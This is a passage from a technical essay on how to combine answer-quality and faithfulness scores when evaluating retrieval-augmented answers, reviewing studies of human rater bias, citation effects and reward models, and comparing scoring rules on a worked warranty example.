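With three sentences and p = 0.8, r is 0.89. If the judge is accurate enough and the mean matches real labels as well as the minimum does, the raters are probably not applying the strict rule. Zhang and colleagues call this averaging bias.

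The table gives the correlation for the minimum, then for the mean.

| Judge | AggreFact-CNN (1,017 summaries) | AggreFact-Other (644) | DiverSumm (563) | HaluEval (20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.07, 0.18 | 0.46, 0.41 | 0.26, 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27, 0.27 | 0.11, 0.21 | 0.38, 0.41 | 0.31, 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39, 0.41 | 0.19, 0.24 | 0.40, 0.41 | 0.39, 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25, 0.23 | 0.14, 0.17 | 0.33, 0.28 | 0.31, 0.40 |
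| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20, 0.21 | 0.15, 0.18 | 0.15, 0.29 | 0.14, 0.26 |

The mean fits better than the minimum for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on each of the other datasets. The gaps are clearly larger than the sampling error only on HaluEval. A small gap doesn't prove that the raters were strict. In a simulation based on AggreFact-CNN, the mean led by only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels came from a rater who accepted any summary with at least half its sentences faithful.

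Judge error could produce the same pattern, because noise harms the minimum more than the mean. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how often a judge could be wrong about a sentence before strict raters would appear to average. The limit is 17.5% on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other, and on the other two benchmarks the test holds for any error rate below one half. They then labelled the sentences of 25 summaries from each benchmark by hand, and every judge's estimated error rate was below the limit. The paper says that the confidence intervals are below it too, but its table gives upper ends between 22% and 26% for all five judges on AggreFact-CNN, so judge error remains a possible explanation there.

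The researchers also reviewed up to 25 summaries per benchmark that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged a sentence. Such summaries made up 2% of the human-approved summaries on AggreFact-CNN, 40% on AggreFact-Other, 7% on DiverSumm and 14% on HaluEval. The researchers confirmed that 10 of 13 flagged sentences were unfaithful on AggreFact-CNN, 22 of 28 on AggreFact-Other, 5 of 10 on DiverSumm and 24 of 27 on HaluEval. One flagged sentence described Barcelona as six points clear, but according to the source their manager was six games from winning the title. Others were scraps of web page, such as an invitation to click for more Manchester United news. The human labels therefore miss some real errors, but the review can't establish how often because it covered only the most suspicious cases.

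### What the averaging-bias study can't settle

The clearest result comes from HaluEval, where no rater gave an overall verdict. The dataset contains 10,000 reference summaries labelled faithful and 10,000 that ChatGPT wrote to be unfaithful. Some of the references contain leftover web text that the source doesn't support, which can make the mean fit the labels better than the minimum even though no person averaged quality and grounding.

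Many of the other labels didn't start as overall verdicts either. On AggreFact-CNN, 399 labels came from overall ratings of consistency. For the rest, annotators marked particular errors, and later researchers converted each set of marks into a single label. If one of these converted labels is wrong, the annotator more likely missed the error than noticed it and chose to ignore it.

In the hand-labelled sample, 54% of the AggreFact-Other sentences were fragments or otherwise unclear. For two of the judges, the maximum fitted the dataset's labels better than the mean did. The maximum passes a summary if any sentence is faithful, a rule that hardly any rater would follow, so the way the software split the text may be distorting the comparison.

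A follow-up avoids some of these difficulties by using sentences that people had labelled directly. The researchers split about 10,000 sentences from two datasets into roughly five small claims each and had the same judges check every claim. The mean again fitted the human labels better than the minimum in all ten comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.16. But when the researchers reviewed 20 sentences that people had accepted and all five judges had faulted, they confirmed an error in only nine. Judge error may therefore account for part of the gap here too.

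So people approve texts that break the strict rule, but it is less certain that they do so by averaging. The study also covers only how verdicts on statements combine into one faithfulness label, not whether people average faithfulness with answer quality, so it is not evidence for the mean of q and g.

### Predicting ratings or enforcing a standard

Whether a rule should match people's ratings depends on what the score is for. If the score is meant to predict which answers customers will like, the ratings are the right target, even where raters missed errors. If it is meant to enforce a standard, such as no unsupported warranty terms, a passing rating for an answer with an invented term is a labelling error, and a rule that disagrees with that rating may be working correctly. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about automatic evaluators, which researchers usually rank by their agreement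 with human labels. An evaluator can rise in that ranking by averaging, without getting better at finding errors.

People can still help enforce a standard if the instructions state it. *RAG-QA Arena* (2024), a test of long answers based on retrieved documents, tells raters to prefer an answer with only truthful information to one with some untruthful information. If both contain untruthful information, raters should prefer the one with less, and if neither does, the one with more helpful information. These rules rank the warranty answers B, D, C, A if the rater accepts D's one empty statement as truthful. A rater might not, because the instructions also say that truthful information should be helpful.

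Other instructions leave the trade-off open. In *RAG-Reward* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025), a language model compares two answers on hallucination, comprehensiveness, verbosity and attribution, then picks an overall winner, giving more weight to the first two. People who followed the same procedure agreed with its choice on 81% of 300 pairs. But the procedure doesn't specify whether an invention is worse than an omission, so two careful raters could disagree about A and B. The guidelines in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) merge the two failures by counting an incomplete answer as less correct, so a low correctness rating could mean either an invention or an omission.

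### What an overall rating rewards

When people rate answers without being given criteria, they seem to give faithfulness little weight. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to rate answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they considered important, and another group to mark specific errors in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors and misstatements of the supplied text lowered it much less.

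Hosking and colleagues also told models to sound either authoritative or unsure, and compared the errors crowdworkers marked with their own careful annotations. The crowdworkers missed more errors when the answer sounded confident. This is a problem for answers like A, because the quality that makes them attractive also makes their fault harder to notice. The models date from 2023, and current ones probably make errors that are harder to spot.

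*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a 2023 dataset in which 1,396 people first stated their priorities and then rated answers from several models to the same prompts. Helpfulness and factuality ranked highest among the stated priorities, at 89.6 and 88.7 out of 100. However, the strongest predictor of the ratings was length, which wasn't in the survey. Answers one standard deviation longer than others to the same prompt scored about 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, while answers with one standard deviation more refusal or disclaimer language scored 2.1 points lower.

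People who said they cared more about an attribute gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it, so the stated priorities weren't meaningless. But people also saw longer answers as more factual, and the study didn't test whether they were. *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024) deliberately varied factual correctness and found no significant effect on how correct users thought the answers were, although users often mentioned correctness in their comments. The result varied by topic, so a larger test might find an effect.

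Citations can similarly mislead people. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing chatbots that search the web. In a sample of 800 conversations, citations that supported their claims were associated with more votes (a coefficient of 0.285), but so were irrelevant citations, almost as strongly (0.273). These are correlations, so the citations may not have caused the votes.

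Researchers seem harder to impress with extra citations. In *SciArena* (2025), they compared answers to scientific questions and clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, and one whose citations were spread over more sources to the same degree was 1.8 points more likely to win. Language models judging the same pairs favoured that spread more than the researchers did, and one penalised extra citations far more heavily, by 12.8 points, so the models can't simply replace expert judges.

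Expertise also affects how people treat omissions. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) compared 50 explanations experts gave for their preferences with 50 from crowdworkers. The experts cited completeness twice as often, while the crowdworkers were more likely to cite conciseness and specific details. Fitting a rule to crowdworkers' ratings might therefore produce a different rule than fitting it to experts' ratings of the same answers.

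### Reward models that have learned general preferences

Developers often replace human raters with a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Most of those choices come from ordinary conversation, with no source to check. *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) tested four general reward models on ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of answers with source texts. When the source didn't contain the answer, the models preferred a truthful refusal to an attempted answer in only 8% to 31% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the source did contain it, they correctly preferred an answer to a refusal in 79% to 93% of pairs. The models appear to have learned to prefer answers to refusals regardless of what the source contains.

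Such a model would probably rate an invented rule about transferring the warranty above the true statement that the warranty doesn't mention transfers. A developer who chose a combining rule by its agreement with that model would select for the same mistake.

Coman and colleagues then built 4,000 training pairs from existing question sets. In each pair, the preferred answer addresses the question and agrees with the source, or declines if the source lacks the answer. The rejected answer misses the question, departs from the source or answers when it should have declined. Reward models trained on these pairs chose the right refusal in 66% to 83% of unanswerable cases. Their overall accuracy was 70% to 75%, compared with 50% to 60% for the general models, but it fell to between 52% and 57% when the researchers left the source texts out of training. A language model labelled the training pairs,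 and the researchers didn't check the labels against human judgements.

The result reversed on another benchmark, RAG-RewardBench, where the general models scored 67% to 74% and the new ones only 59% to 63%. When Coman and colleagues removed the source texts, the general models lost only 3 to 5 points and the new ones improved. The researchers suspect that the benchmark mostly measures general preferences. They have an interest in that conclusion, but if a model can order most pairs correctly without seeing the source, the pairs aren't a good test of grounding. Any developer can run this check on their own test set.

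### Counting correctly ordered pairs

A better test starts from the developer's preferred ranking of the answers, which is determined by how bad each kind of failure is. The fact-by-fact score suggested earlier added one point for each correct fact in a warranty answer and subtracted one for each invention. If each invention subtracts c points instead, A scores 3 − 7c, B scores 3, C scores 3 − 2c and D scores 0.

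If the penalty for an invention, c, is more than 1.5 correct facts, the order is B, D, C, A, the same as under the instructions in *RAG-QA Arena*. If c is between about 0.43 and 1.5, C moves above D, and if c is below 0.43, the order is B, C, A, D. No value of c puts C above B, because the two contain the same number of correct facts. A developer who wants C first must value something else, such as an attempt at every part of the question. That could make sense if an employee checks each draft against the warranty, removes the inventions and mainly needs something to work from on each part. The developer might then want the order C, B, A, D.

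Four answers form six pairs, and a rule gets a pair right if it gives the better answer the higher score.

| Rule | Its order | Pairs right if B, D, C, A is wanted | Pairs right if C, B, A, D is wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | B, A, C, D | 3 | 4 |
| Minimum | C, B, A, D | 3 | 6 |
| Geometric mean | B, C, A, D | 4 | 5 |
| Gate: q if g ≥ 0.9, otherwise 0 | B, D, then A and C tied | 5 and a tie | 2 and a tie |
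| Smooth gate plus 0.1 × g | B, D, C, A | 6 | 3 |

When unsupported claims do serious harm, the mean and the minimum do no better than a random order would on average, while the gate fails only to separate A from C. When the developer wants an attempt at every part, the minimum matches the wanted order exactly and the gate is the worst of the five rules. The answers and scores are the same in both cases, so the best rule depends on the order the developer wants.

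The count gives every mistake equal weight, which may not suit how the score is used. If the wanted order is B, D, C, A, the mean and the minimum both get three pairs right, but the mean puts B first and the minimum puts C first. If the system shows the owner only the top answer, the mean does better, because the owner gets a correct partial answer instead of one with two inventions. A developer who uses the score to select answers should also count how often each rule ranks the wanted answer first.

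In a real test, most pairs will be uninformative because the rules order them the same way. The mean and the minimum disagree on only two of the six warranty pairs, B against C and A against C. A developer can test the rules more efficiently by scoring a large pool of answers, finding the pairs that two rules order differently, and asking people to judge those. One rule must be right about each such pair, unless people consider the answers equally good. With 100 pairs from different questions, two equally good rules could easily split them 60 to 40 by chance, so a 55 to 45 split is weak evidence that either rule is better. The developer should also record how often the rules disagree in the whole pool, because the choice between them hardly matters if they disagree on only 1% of pairs.

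The people judging these pairs need the source, enough knowledge of the subject to notice an omission, and written instructions that state the order of priorities. They should check each statement before comparing the answers, because they can miss a single error if they judge by overall impression. It also helps if they score q and g for the same answers. If a rule orders the pairs correctly with the human scores but not with the judge's, the developer needs a better judge rather than a different rule.

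Checking whether a rule ranks finished answers as human judges do is a fair test if the rule will be used to compare systems or select answers. Before using the rule as a training reward, the developer should also edit some answers and see which changes raise the score, because a model in training will produce answers that the test set doesn't contain.

Whichever rule does best, the developer should report q and g beside the combined score. *MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark of conversations about documents, reports human scores for faithfulness, appropriateness, naturalness and completeness alongside their harmonic mean and the share of comparisons each system won. Readers can see that the models did well on naturalness and appropriateness and less well on faithfulness and completeness. A reader who ranks the two failures differently can use the separate averages for q and g to see which one a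 system is prone to. But to apply another rule, such as a gate, they would need the scores for each answer, which the developer can publish with the test set.
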